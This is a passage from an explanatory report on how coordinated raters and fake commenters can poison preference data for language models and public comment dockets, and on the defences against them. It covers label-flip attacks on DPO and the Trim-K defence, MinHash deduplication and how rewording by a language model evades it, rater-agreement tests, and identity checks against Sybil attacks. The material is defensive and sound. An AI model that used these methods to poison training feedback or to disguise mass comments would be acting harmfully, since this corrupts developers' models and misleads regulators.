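The same correction can make matters worse when the false labels come from a bloc. A bloc with 20% of the labels lowers the observed rate to 0.48. If the developer assumes that 20% of labels flipped at random, the corrected rate is 0.28/0.6 ≈ 0.47, which is further from the truth. Random errors pull the rate towards one half, so the correction moves it away from one half. Once a bloc has reversed the majority, this moves the rate towards the bloc's answer. Dividing 0.48 by 0.8 would recover the true rate of 0.6, but the developer would have to know that the false labels all favour B.

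Other methods give less weight to labels that disagree with the model's predictions. This works when errors are scattered, because most labels on similar examples are right. But if a bloc supplies most of the labels on a topic, the model learns the bloc's preference, and these methods then give less weight to the honest labels.

In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai, who also developed the label-reversal attack, published a defence against it called Trim-K in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*. Trim-K scores each pair by how much reversing its label would change the gradient, then discards the K pairs with the highest scores. The score is the same whichever label the pair has, so the developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. A softer version keeps the high-scoring pairs but gives them less weight. Either version can include a penalty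 that keeps the trained model close to its starting point.

The method comes with a guarantee. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the highest score among the pairs that remain. Then, whichever labels the attacker reverses, the gradient differs from the one that honest labels would have given by at most

(K × δ + S) / N + K × δ / (N − K)

The first part accounts for the good data the developer throws away, and the second accounts for the false labels that remain. The guarantee holds only if the attacker reversed no more than K labels. It also applies only to a simplified model that learns one weight for each of a fixed set of features, and only if training stays within a limited distance of the starting point.

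Even then, the guarantee is weak. With no defence, K reversed labels can change the gradient by at most S/N, and the bound for Trim-K contains S/N plus two further terms. That bound limits the damage but does not prove that trimming reduces it, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained simplified models on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset drawn from Reddit, and reversed 30% of the labels in three ways. The table shows the distance between each resulting policy and one trained with plain DPO on the original labels, where zero means no difference.

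| Training method | Random reversals | Reversals with the highest scores | Reversals aimed at a target policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Loss with a known flip rate | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Plain DPO with penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

The loss with a known flip rate worked best against random reversals, but under the targeted attack it did far worse than no defence, as the arithmetic would suggest. A method that gives less weight to surprising labels did almost as badly under the targeted attack, at 1.066. Trim-K did very well when the attacker reversed exactly the pairs it discards, but it did worse than plain DPO under the targeted attack, because those pairs included only 42% of the false labels. Adding the penalty helped much more than trimming. The method that did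 best against the targeted attack, at 0.103, was designed for a different problem, data that is unrepresentative of later use.

Yang and colleagues call the 30% setting a severe stress test rather than an estimate of what real attackers do. With fewer false labels, the defence could do more harm than good. In smaller experiments on three datasets, when the targeted attack reversed 5% of the labels, every method with the penalty ended two to three times as far from the honest policy as plain DPO. When it reversed 20%, Trim-K with the penalty beat plain DPO on all three.

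A developer would also have to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method discards good data. Yang and colleagues tested how well K could be chosen by comparing the results with a policy trained on the original labels, but a developer under attack would not have such a policy. These defences are therefore hard to recommend as a default, and are most useful to a developer who already has reason to think a large share of the labels are false.

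### Raters who cannot choose their pairs

In most of these studies, the attacker sees the whole dataset and picks the most valuable labels to reverse, but a paid rater sees only the pairs that the developer or vendor assigns. The published results therefore overstate what a bloc of the same size could do.

If pairs are assigned to raters at random, a bloc with 1% of the raters gets about 1% of the labels on every topic and cannot concentrate on one, such as medicine doses. Where the other raters split 60–40, the bloc would reduce the reward gap between the two answers only from 0.41 to 0.38. Collecting several labels per pair limits the bloc further. If each pair goes to five randomly chosen raters and 5% of raters belong to a bloc, three or more of its members will label the same pair in only about one case in 860.

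Experiments that reverse labels at random, by contrast, understate a bloc's influence. They reflect the fact that raters can't choose which pairs they judge, but not that a bloc can make all its false labels favour the same thing, such as longer answers or a particular company. A bloc's influence should lie somewhere between that of random errors and that of an attacker who can alter any label.

A bloc gains more control when it can influence which pairs it sees. If raters can skip tasks without penalty, its members can wait for the topic they care about. A bloc also has more influence over specialised work, because fewer people do it. If only 20 raters handle a language, four accounts supply a fifth of the labels, which is enough to reverse a 60–40 split among the other raters. Users who rate a chatbot's answers have even more control over what they rate, because they write the prompts.

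Whoever decides which rater judges which answer can influence the labels, even when every rater is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who is quicker than Bob to call health answers unsafe, while Bob is quicker to call political answers unsafe. With one answer of each kind to assign, someone who wants more "unsafe" labels can give Alice the health answer and Bob the political one, and each still judges one answer honestly.

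Tests with existing ratings used people's past judgements to decide whose ratings of new items to include. Each person's workload and the number of raters per item stayed the same. In one test on the safety of chatbot answers, the trained model flagged 72% of new answers as unsafe, compared with 16% when the selection ignored past judgements. The effect varied widely, and in another test on the same dataset the share rose only from 0% to 5%. With ratings of hazards in road videos, selecting ratings this way could move the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale.

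A data vendor that keeps records of its raters could do the same without creating any false accounts, and checks on the raters' identities or honesty would not detect it. A developer can reduce this risk by fixing the assignments with a rule that ignores past judgements. When Liu and colleagues fixed only some of the assignments for the road videos this way, the models steered towards high scores and those steered towards low scores ended up closer together.

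## Finding duplicate comments and coordinated raters

Someone who submits thousands of comments usually reuses text, and someone who controls many rater accounts usually expresses similar opinions through them. Software can search for both kinds of repetition. Duplicate comments are easier to find because software can compare their text. Most preference labels contain only a choice between two answers, so a developer has to look for raters whose choices match suspiciously often, although honest raters' choices often match too.

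### How software finds copied letters

Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, so an agency can hash every comment in a docket and count the repeats. The nearly eight million identical sentences in the 2017 net neutrality docket would form one group. But changing a single comma produces a completely different string, so a template letter with "Dear Sir" added would not be grouped with the other copies.

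Software finds near-duplicates by measuring how much text two letters share. It usually cuts each letter into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of a few words or characters. Suppose a campaign's template reads, "I urge the agency to withdraw this rule because it will raise heating costs for working families." These 17 words make 15 three-word shingles, beginning with "I urge the", "urge the agency" and "the agency to". If a supporter changes "heating" to "energy", three shingles change and 12 stay the same.

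The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number that appear in either one. For the template and the edited copy, it is

J = 12 / (15 + 15 − 12) = 12/18 ≈ 0.67

One edit matters less in a longer letter. A 200-word template has 198 shingles, so changing a word in the middle lowers the similarity only to 0.97. If a supporter adds a 50-word personal story at the end, the similarity is 198/248, or about 0.80.

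Comparing every pair of comments takes too long in a large docket. Leskovec (2025) calculates that a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and that checking them all would take five days at a million comparisons a second. At that speed, checking the 22 million net neutrality comments would take more than seven years.

MinHash, which *PUFFER* (2026) credits to Broder's 1997 work, reduces each letter to a short list of numbers. For each number in the list, the software uses a hash function to give every shingle an effectively random value, then keeps the smallest value in each letter. The template and its edited copy contain 18 distinct shingles between them, and each is equally likely to have the smallest value. If that shingle is one of the 12 they share, both letters get the same minimum; otherwise their minimums differ. The chance of a match is therefore 12/18, which is the Jaccard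 similarity.

Repeating this with 100 hash functions gives each letter a list of 100 numbers, called its signature. The share of positions where two signatures match estimates how similar the letters are. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a paper on cleaning a collection of Somali web pages, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(J(1−J)/k), where J is the similarity and k is the length of the signature. With 100 numbers and a similarity of 0.8, the standard error is 0.04.

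The last step, banding, avoids comparing every pair of signatures. The software splits the 100 numbers into, say, 20 bands of five and compares two letters only if they match on all five numbers in at least one band. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025) derives the chance of this for two texts with similarity s, using b bands of r numbers. They match throughout a given band with probability s^r, so they fail to match in that band with probability 1 − s^r, and in every band with probability (1 − s^r)^b. The chance that the software compares them is therefore

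P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

| Similarity of the two texts | Chance of comparison, 20 bands of 5 | Chance of comparison, 14 bands of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.50 | 47% | 5% |
| 0.67 | 94% | 43% |
| 0.80 | 99.96% | 92% |

With 20 bands of five, the software would almost certainly compare the template with the copy that includes a personal story. It would also compare about 19% of pairs with a similarity of only 0.4, but it can then quickly calculate their exact similarity and reject them. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses 14 bands of eight to clean web text for training language models. That setting makes fewer unnecessary comparisons but would miss more than half of pairs like the 17-word template and its edited copy. An agency trying to find a whole campaign should usually accept the extra comparisons.

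*Mix, MinHash, and Match* then joins matching pairs into chains. If letter A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go into one group, even if A and C have little in common. This helps against software that swaps words in a template, because some copies get the same words by chance and link the others. But a letter that quotes two opposing templates at length could merge their campaigns into one group, so someone should read a sample from each large group before the agency reports its size.

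### Letters reworded by a language model

A language model could rewrite the heating letter as "Please drop this proposal, since people on ordinary wages would pay more to keep warm." The new version makes the same point as the template but shares no three-word sequence with it, so their similarity is zero. Under the formula, the two letters have no chance of being compared, whatever the number and size of the bands.

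Even crude rewording makes copies much harder to detect. If software swaps one word in five at random, a three-word shingle survives with probability 0.8³, or about 51%. The letter's similarity to the template falls to about 0.34, and the chance that the two are compared, using 20 bands of five, falls to about 9%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that translations can also have low Jaccard similarity, as can a short passage inside a much longer document. A supporter who adds 400 words to a 200-word template would probably escape detection without trying to. An agency that has the template can detect it inside longer letters by measuring what share of the template's shingles appears in each letter, instead of Jaccard similarity.

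Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, written when ChatGPT was new, predicted that such rewording would strain the tools agencies use to group comments. In the paper's test, ChatGPT wrote an objection to a Labor Department proposal that was comparable to a campaign letter, and the objection could quickly be turned into a supportive comment. In July 2026, Cohn reported in *IRS blitzed with AI-generated comments on proposed tax rules* that the IRS and the Treasury were receiving an overwhelming number of comments, many of them AI-generated.

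Embeddings can find some of these groups. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The rewritten heating letter should get a list close to the template's, even though it shares almost none of the template's wording.

Texts with similar embeddings don't always have the same meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues used embeddings to find prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. In one dataset, seven pairs scored above their similarity threshold of 0.70, but only three of them meant the same thing. The other four differed in ways that should have changed their harmfulness ratings. This is a small sample. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches, but it would also miss more rewritten letters. Embeddings can also put opposing letters close together, because "I support this rule" and "I oppose this rule"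 share a subject and most of their words.

The larger difficulty is that honest people who agree also write letters with similar meanings. Two strangers are very unlikely to produce the same 200 words, so shared wording is strong evidence of a common source. But a thousand people worried about their heating bills will make much the same point in their own words. An agency can use embeddings to group all the letters that make the same argument and answer it once, but it should not treat the size of the group as evidence that someone organised it.

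Software meant to recognise AI-written text is not much help either. Brookings notes that it is not fully reliable and that an agency could do little with the results, since a real person may submit a letter that a chatbot drafted.

Rewording letters doesn't change the records of how they arrived. Reporters investigating the 2017 comments learned more by looking at who had uploaded them than by reading them. Brookings described a Regulations.gov channel for bulk submissions that required a registered key and accepted at most 500 comments an hour. A campaign with one key would need at least 40 hours to submit 20,000 letters, and all of them could be traced to that key, however different they looked.

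### Posting one letter for thousands

Once an agency has grouped a campaign's letters, it has to decide what to show the public. The Administrative Conference of the United States suggested in 2021 that agencies could post one example of identical comments, or only the parts that differ. It said the published total should include every copy, and that agencies should report the number of copies separately if they can. It also asked them to consider that people want to check that their own letters arrived, which is harder when the docket shows only someone else's copy.

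When the EPA finds duplicate or near-duplicate comments from a campaign, it posts one sample with the campaign's total count. If an organiser sends the comments as a bundle, the agency posts them all, except paper form letters and postcards, for which it posts one sample.

This practice probably explains most of the gap between the 121,798 comments the EPA received in its water docket and the 2,095 it posted. If the 47 campaign records that Marcum and Haddad counted there accounted for the whole gap, each would represent about 2,550 letters on average. But the 47 may be a mistake, because their link for it leads to a different EPA docket, which their table lists as having 47 comments received and 47 posted. Anyone could check whether the practice explains the gap by adding up the campaign totals that the EPA is supposed to post with its sample letters.

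Without those totals, outsiders can't tell whether letters were grouped or the count was false. An EPA air pollution docket that closed in April 2025 listed 20,979 comments as received and 194 as posted. Grouping could explain the gap, but so could the Regulations.gov loophole that let commenters inflate the counter until September 2026.

Agencies also publish comments differently, which makes their published counts hard to compare. The Forest Service posted all 19,826 comments it received on a document whose comment period closed in October 2026. A campaign of 20,000 letters can add 20,000 published comments at one agency and only one at another. Marcum and Paine's figures on docket sizes count only published comments, so they understate participation at the EPA.

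The officials who answer the letters should use the full set, not just the public sample. In the earlier example about medicine doses, an AI developer received 20,000 copies of one letter and a single useful objection. If that objection had been an extra sentence in one of the copies, a developer that read only a representative copy would have missed it. The software should remove the wording each letter shares with the template and pass the rest to a person. Most of that text will be greetings and names, but it would also include the objection.

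### The Comment Integrity and Management Act

The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would originally have written representative posting into law. As introduced by Clay Higgins, a Louisiana Republican, it required agencies to identify, where practicable, comments from mass campaigns and to label them. An agency could then post one copy for the whole campaign, as long as it included the number of identical or "substantively identical" letters that copy represented. If the letters varied, the agency could post just one version, so a useful paragraph that someone had added to the template might never appear in the public docket.

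The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), the House Oversight Committee chairman's replacement text, appeared two days before the committee considered the bill. It keeps the duty to label mass comments and the requirement that agencies verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each online comment. It drops the permission to post one copy and the duty to state the number. Under another clause, nothing in the bill affects how agencies consider mass comments.

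The committee approved the bill by 24 votes to 19 on July 22, 2026. According to Legis1, only Republicans voted for it and only Democrats voted against it. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists the bill as amended but has no amendment on file. The committee probably adopted the chairman's text, but that record does not confirm it. In the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026), Higgins said that changes to the bill addressed the Democrats' concerns, but he did not specify the changes. LegiScan shows no action after the committee vote.

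An earlier version of the bill got further. It passed the House in May 2024 and reached the Senate's calendar that December, according to The Lobby's *Comment Integrity and Management Act of 2024* (2024), but the Senate never voted on it. ACUS (2024) described this version as based on the Conference's own 2021 recommendation.

Without the dropped clauses, the EPA could presumably still post sample letters, as it did before the bill. But an agency that posted one letter in place of thousands would have no new duty to say how many that letter represented, which is the information outsiders most need.

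The labelling duty could also work unevenly. Letters reworded by a language model may well count as "substantively identical" under the bill, but software that compares wording will not find them. The labels would then go mostly to groups that openly ask members to sign a template, while a campaign that disguised its letters would appear in the docket as thousands of independent comments.

### Test questions

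Comparing text helps little with preference labels. Even the short justifications that NVIDIA collected with its labels are hard to compare. A ten-word justification has only eight three-word shingles, so changing one word in the middle lowers the similarity to 5/11, or 0.45. Honest raters are also likely to repeat stock phrases such as "more accurate and easier to read".

Developers and vendors therefore check the choices themselves. They commonly mix in test questions, which are pairs of answers where the developer already knows which is better. For example, one answer might give the wrong capital of France. If a rater must get at least eight of ten test questions right, someone who clicks at random passes about 5% of the time, while a careful rater who is right 95% of the time fails about 1% of the time.

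Test questions with known answers work well against random clicking, but a bloc can pass them easily. If its members want to change the labels on condolence messages or one company's products, they can still correctly name the capital of France without undermining that aim. They can also share the test questions they recognise. A rater who secretly uses a chatbot will usually pass too, as Westwood's survey program passed nearly all of its attention checks.

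Test questions would catch a bloc only if they covered the subject it wants to influence. The developer can write such questions about medicine doses, where some answers are plainly wrong. For condolence messages, the developer would have to decide which style is correct, and the test would then remove honest raters who prefer another.

### When three copies outvote two honest raters

Where no answer is known in advance, a developer can measure how often raters agree. The raw percentage can mislead. If two people both pick the longer answer 80% of the time for unrelated reasons, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A standard correction, Cohen's kappa, is

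κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two raters agree on 70% of pairs, kappa is only 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06. If each had picked the longer answer half the time, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 70% agreement would give a kappa of 0.4.

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a more ambitious method in 1979, originally for combining doctors' judgements. Their model assumes that every item has a true answer that nobody observes, and that each rater has their own error rates. The usual procedure begins by treating the majority's answer on each item as true. It then estimates each rater's error rates against those answers, works out the answers again with more weight on raters who seem accurate, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. In the simplest version, with two possible answers and a single accuracy a for each rater, a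 rater's vote has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)).

This works well when raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that five accounts label the same 100 pairs of answers, and one answer in each pair is clearly better. Two accounts belong to honest raters, who are each right on 90 pairs. The other three belong to a bloc and submit identical labels, which are right on 70 pairs and deliberately wrong on 30.

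The bloc has three of the five votes on every pair, so the procedure starts by treating all the bloc's answers as true and scores its accounts as 100% accurate. If the honest raters' mistakes are spread evenly, each agrees with the bloc on 63 of the 70 pairs it labelled correctly and 3 of the 30 it labelled falsely, so each scores 66%. The next round gives the bloc even more weight, and the answers never change. The developer would conclude that the three dishonest accounts were its best raters and might send them more work.

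This happens because the model assumes that raters answer independently. Three independent people could match on all 100 pairs only if each were almost perfectly accurate or unusually lucky, so the model estimates that all three are highly accurate. It cannot represent one person using three accounts. Three raters who copy their answers from the same chatbot would get the same inflated accuracy estimates, even if they hadn't coordinated.

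Random assignment makes this case less likely, because a small bloc will seldom have three accounts on the same pair. But the model also treats differences of taste as mistakes, and random assignment does not solve that problem. A rater who prefers long condolence messages when most raters prefer short ones might get an estimated accuracy of 30%, which gives a weight of ln(0.3/0.7), or about −0.85. Because the weight is negative, the model counts this rater's votes for long messages as evidence that short ones are better.

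### Raters who agree too often

A developer could treat very high agreement as a warning sign instead of rewarding it. Suppose every rater labels the same 60 pairs, and any two honest raters have a 70% chance of agreeing on each pair, independently of the others. Two accounts that match on 58 or more pairs look suspicious, because the chance of two honest raters doing so is only about 1.8 in 10 million.

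But a workforce of 10,000 raters contains about 50 million pairs. If each innocent pair has a 1.8 in 10 million chance of being flagged, the developer would flag about nine pairs even if nobody had cheated. An investigator who saw only one of these pairs, along with those odds, might think the case was proved.

Raising the threshold removes most false alarms. At 59 matches, the expected number of innocent pairs flagged falls to about 0.7, and at 60 it falls to about 0.03. A bloc can respond by having each account change a few of its answers at random. If each account changes 5%, two of them will agree on about 90% of answers and will rarely match on all 60.

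Looking for clusters of suspicious pairs is more promising. With the threshold at 58, a bloc of 40 such accounts would produce about 52 suspicious pairs, all among those 40 accounts. The nine innocent pairs would be scattered across the workforce, with only about a 1% chance that any two shared a member.

Honest raters can form clusters too, because some people think alike. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 raters belong to the same profession and agree with one another 85% of the time. About 19 of their 4,950 pairs would reach 58 matches by chance. The developer would see a dense cluster that looked much like a bloc, but everyone in it would be an honest rater with similar training. Raters who share a religion or a language could produce the same pattern.

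Agreement on unusual answers is stronger evidence of coordination than agreement on common ones. If 95% of raters prefer answer A, two accounts both choosing A is almost no evidence of coordination, but two honest raters would both choose B only about 1 time in 400. Several such matches would be strong evidence, unless the two people sincerely share an uncommon taste.

All these calculations assume that the raters have labelled the same pairs, which ordinary collection does not ensure. Suppose 6,400 people each label 500 pairs, and five people label each pair. Each rater then has 2,000 overlaps with other raters, four for each pair, but these are spread over 6,399 people, so two raters have on average only about 0.3 pairs in common. A developer that wants to run this test has to give everyone a common set of pairs, and members of a bloc who compare their assignments may notice which pairs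 they all receive.

A developer can best use a cluster to decide which accounts to investigate. It can then check whether those accounts share payment details, log in from the same devices or submit labels in the same order at the same times. These records could distinguish 40 accounts in one office from 40 nurses in different cities, though a careful group would try to hide the links. Counting rules would separately determine how much weight a confirmed group should keep.

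### What filters do to honest raters

A filter can judge most raters correctly and still remove mostly honest people. Suppose a bloc has 100 of 10,000 accounts, and a filter catches 80% of the bloc but also removes 5% of the 9,900 honest raters. It removes 80 dishonest accounts and 495 honest ones, so 86% of the accounts it removes are honest.

If those 495 people resemble the other honest raters, removing them loses some data but hardly changes the result. If they differ, the filter can distort the result more than the bloc did. Suppose honest raters prefer answer A by 60 to 40 and the whole bloc chooses B. Without a filter, A gets 59.4% of the votes. If 80% of the honest raters whom the filter removes prefer A, its share falls to 58.8% after filtering, further from the honest raters' 60%.

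Ghafouri and colleagues found that the people a filter removes can differ from those it keeps. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts they studied. Filtering for consistency made the collective verdict stricter, because the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. A model trained on the filtered ratings might refuse more requests, but the team did not train one and says it is unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

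The abstract describes the 13 points as the shift in the average rating caused by filtering, but in the analysis it is the difference between the two halves. If both halves supplied the same number of ratings, dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

The link between consistency and strictness may also come partly from how the team measured consistency. It counted scores as inconsistent when the same person rated similar prompts 15 or more points apart. Someone who gives every prompt 100 can never be inconsistent on this measure, and using the whole scale creates many chances to be. A filter based on this measure would favour people who give uniform scores.

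Inconsistency was also too common to identify bad raters. In PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, the typical rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a chatbot answers "Hello" with a greeting. Inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks, and their demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of it, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

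A more cautious approach is to remove questions, such as the greeting, instead of people. The team examined 44 cases in which someone had given conflicting scores to exactly the same exchange, and judged that in 25 of them the content offered no plausible basis for a stable preference. A developer could drop such exchanges and keep the raters, who may have firm views on other subjects. The number of cases is small and the classification depends on the researchers' judgement, but dropping a greeting doesn't exclude anyone's views.

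Showing every rater a few pairs more than once would reveal which questions produce unstable answers. It would not expose a coordinated group, because its members can follow the same instructions each time. To find such a group, a developer needs the clusters and account records. Before removing the suspected accounts, the developer should compare the results with and without them. If removing a group reverses the verdict on many questions, the developer needs stronger evidence that the group is dishonest than if the removal changes almost nothing.

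## What identity checks can and cannot establish

An identity check at sign-up could keep a bloc out before its accounts submit anything, so the developer would not have to find them in the data later. How well this works depends on what the check establishes. For example, proving that a user is human does not prove that the user has only one account.

### Five separate claims

Suppose a California regulator asks the state's residents to comment on a rule and receives a letter signed "Ana Ruiz, Fresno". A check could support any of five claims:

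1. A human being sent the letter.
2. The sender is a different person from everyone else who commented.
3. Ana Ruiz is a real person.
4. Ana Ruiz sent this letter or agreed to it.
5. The sender is eligible to take part, which here means living in California.

Whether a name is real is a separate question from whether the commenter is human, eligible and distinct from every other commenter. In 2017, contractors for the broadband industry put real people's names on comments those people had never seen. Someone who comments once under an invented name may still meet all three conditions.

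Counting opinions requires distinct participants, but not their names. Names matter more when a comment's weight depends on who wrote it. The Regulatory Review notes that a false name can make a layperson's opinion look like an expert's, or a company's objection look like the views of local residents.

All five claims can be true even when the opinion is not the sender's own. They are all true, for example, of a real resident who is paid to send a dictated letter.

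### What each tool supports

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI can now solve CAPTCHAs, and that bots can also send them to human workers, who solve them for a fraction of a cent each. At a tenth of a cent, solving one for each of the industry's 8.5 million comments in 2017 would have cost $8,500. Even if no software could solve CAPTCHAs, one person could still create many accounts by solving a CAPTCHA for each.

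Confirming an email address shows that someone controls the mailbox, but one person can open many mailboxes. Phone numbers are somewhat harder to collect, although online services sell virtual ones. A payment card may carry a name, but people can get around this check too by using virtual cards, and requiring a card excludes people who don't have one.

Checking a government document against a live photo gives much stronger evidence and can help confirm a person's name, age and sometimes place of residence. The check shows that participants are distinct only if the checker compares each new person with those already enrolled. Adler and colleagues warn that AI can fake a selfie of someone holding a driving licence, and that fraudsters can buy photos of real people holding up their passports.

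| Tool | Human | Distinct | Real name | Named person submitted it | Eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA | Weakly | No | No | No | No |
| Confirmed email | No | Weakly | No | Only if the address is verifiably theirs | Rarely |
| Phone number | Weakly | Weakly | No | Only if the number is verifiably theirs | Hints at country |
| Payment account | Weakly | Weakly | Partly | Weakly | Hints at country |
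| Document with live photo | Yes, unless faked | Yes, with a search for repeats | Yes | At sign-up only | Often |
| Personhood credential | Yes, at enrolment | Up to one per issuer | No, by design | No | Only with another credential |

### Proof of personhood

Proof of personhood is meant to show that participants are distinct people without revealing who they are. In the version that Adler and colleagues propose, an issuer such as a government first checks that an applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. This check depends on something offline, such as an in-person visit or a passport. The issuer then puts a digital credential on the person's phone.

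When the person signs up for a website, the phone uses a cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one or anything else about it. The website also receives a pseudonym that works only there. If the person tries to open a second account, the website can tell that someone has already used the credential and refuse. Other websites see different pseudonyms, so the websites and the issuer could not use the credential to trace the person even if they pooled their records.

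Adler and colleagues want several institutions to issue credentials, so that no single one controls access. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, but someone could collect one from each. If a developer accepts credentials from three issuers, 667 cooperating people could open 2,001 accounts. A dishonest issuer could also create credentials for people who do not exist.

The paper lists public input on the design of AI systems as a possible use. Adler and Hitzig were both at OpenAI when the paper appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded World, a company that sells proof of personhood, although the paper does not endorse any particular system.

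World's main check uses the Orb, a device that photographs a person's face and irises to confirm that they have not enrolled before. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) explains that World ID now has three levels, which require a selfie, a government document and a visit to an Orb respectively, and that each service chooses which level to accept. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, World's "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb. If a developer says only that it accepts World ID, we therefore can't tell how strong its check is.

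### Why someone has to issue the identities

All these tools except the CAPTCHA depend on an outside body that issues identities, such as a phone company, a bank or a government. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) proved that a large system cannot realistically keep out false identities without a central authority.

Douceur imagined a network of computers that can identify one another only through messages. Each honest computer presents one identity, but a dishonest one may present many. Without an authority to consult, a computer can accept a newcomer only by testing it or by trusting others that vouch for it.

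A test might ask each newcomer to solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest computer to solve in time, so an attacker with ρ times that computer's resources can pass as ρ different participants. If the weakest computer is an old phone, an attacker with 500 times its computing power can pass as 500 participants.

Everyone also has to take the test at the same time. If the puzzle takes one minute and newcomers can join whenever they like, a single computer can solve one puzzle after another and create 1,440 identities a day.

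Vouching has similar problems. If a newcomer needs three existing participants to vouch for it, three dishonest participants can vouch for as many invented ones as they like. Even one dishonest computer can exploit the rule if the honest ones test newcomers at different times. It presents a new identity to each group of three honest computers, passes their test, and uses their support to get that identity accepted everywhere. With 300 honest computers, it can create 100 identities this way. In general, with C honest computers and q required vouchers, it can create C/q identities, rounded down.

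To prevent this, participants would need nearly equal resources, everyone would have to test all the identities at once, and the number of vouchers required would have to exceed the number of dishonest participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for a large network. They are no more realistic for a public website, where users arrive at different times, with computing resources ranging from an old phone to a rented data centre.

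A developer that runs such a website already decides which accounts to accept, but that control does not help much without some evidence about the people behind the accounts. Douceur also warned that designers can overlook their system's dependence on an outside authority. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so a change in how addresses were allocated could have undermined its security. Limiting votes by internet address, as Min and colleagues suggested for Arena, has the same weakness.

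### What a bloc would have to spend

Douceur's result shows that attacks remain possible, but an attack can be possible and still cost more than it is worth. Let n be the number of identities an attacker needs, c the cost of each one, and V the value of the result to the attacker. A check deters an attacker who is out for profit when

n × c > V

In 2017, the broadband industry paid about $0.49 each for supposedly genuine comments. Inventing them presumably cost the contractors less. The student who flooded the docket with comments for the opposing side probably paid almost nothing per comment.

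The number of identities needed to reverse a preference result depends on how closely honest raters are divided. If 10,000 honest raters compare the same two answers and 60% prefer answer A, a bloc needs 2,001 accounts to make answer B win. If 51% prefer A, it needs 201. The table uses the 2017 price and two asking prices that AlgorithmWatch's reporters found for paid-rater accounts.

| Cost per identity | Cost to reverse a 60–40 split | Cost to reverse a 51–49 split |
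|---|---|---|
| $0.49 | $980 | $98 |
| $25 | $50,025 | $5,025 |
| $70 | $140,070 | $14,070 |

If reversing the result is worth $100,000 to the attacker, only the $70 accounts are expensive enough to deter an attack on the 60–40 question. Protecting the 51–49 question would take a cost of about $500 per identity, which is more than any identity in the table costs. A developer should therefore not rely on the same check for every question.

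Detecting false accounts raises the attacker's cost further. If the developer catches and removes 80% of them, the attacker has to buy five for every one that survives. At $25 per account, reversing the 60–40 split would then cost about $250,000, which is more than the reversal is worth.

The attacker can also reuse accounts. If the 2,001 accounts that cost $140,070 can each vote on 50 questions before anyone notices, the cost falls to about $2,800 per question. V should therefore include everything the attacker can do with the accounts, not just the result of one vote.

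The formula also fits public comments less well, because a campaign has no fixed number of comments to reach. If a check had raised the price to $5 per comment in 2017, the industry could still have bought 840,000 comments with its $4.2 million, which would have looked like an enormous response. A higher price also does little to deter people who want to make a political point or cause trouble and don't much care what they spend.

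### Rented people

Even strong checks that each account belongs to a different person don't protect the feedback when real people rent out their accounts. If an organiser rents 40 accounts from 40 people, the developer correctly concludes that 40 different people signed up, but the organiser decides all the labels.

The ordinary cost formula can fail here because the developer pays for the work, including the attacker's. If an attacker rented an account like the $35-an-hour one that AlgorithmWatch's reporters tried to buy, and kept half the pay, they would earn $17.50 an hour while pushing the model in a chosen direction, so the cost per identity would be negative.

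Adler and colleagues propose limiting the transfer of credentials by making them expire or by requiring holders to authenticate again periodically. They warn that without limits on how often a person can use a credential, "authentication farms" may emerge, in which people pass the check and then hand their accounts to AI.

World's service for Zoom is an example of repeated checking. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how it compares the face image from the Orb with a live selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, a badge appears beside the participant. The badge stays active on the account for 24 hours by default, and employers can extend this to 30 days.

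If a rater service used the same design, an account owner could pass the check in the morning and let someone else work until the next day. More frequent checks would make renting an account less convenient and more expensive. If an owner charged $5 for each appearance on camera, one check a month would add $5 to the monthly cost of an account, while daily checks would add about $150. But no identity check can detect an owner who sits at the computer all day and chooses whatever answers the organiser dictates, because the ratings still come from the verified person.

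### How US agencies treat identity

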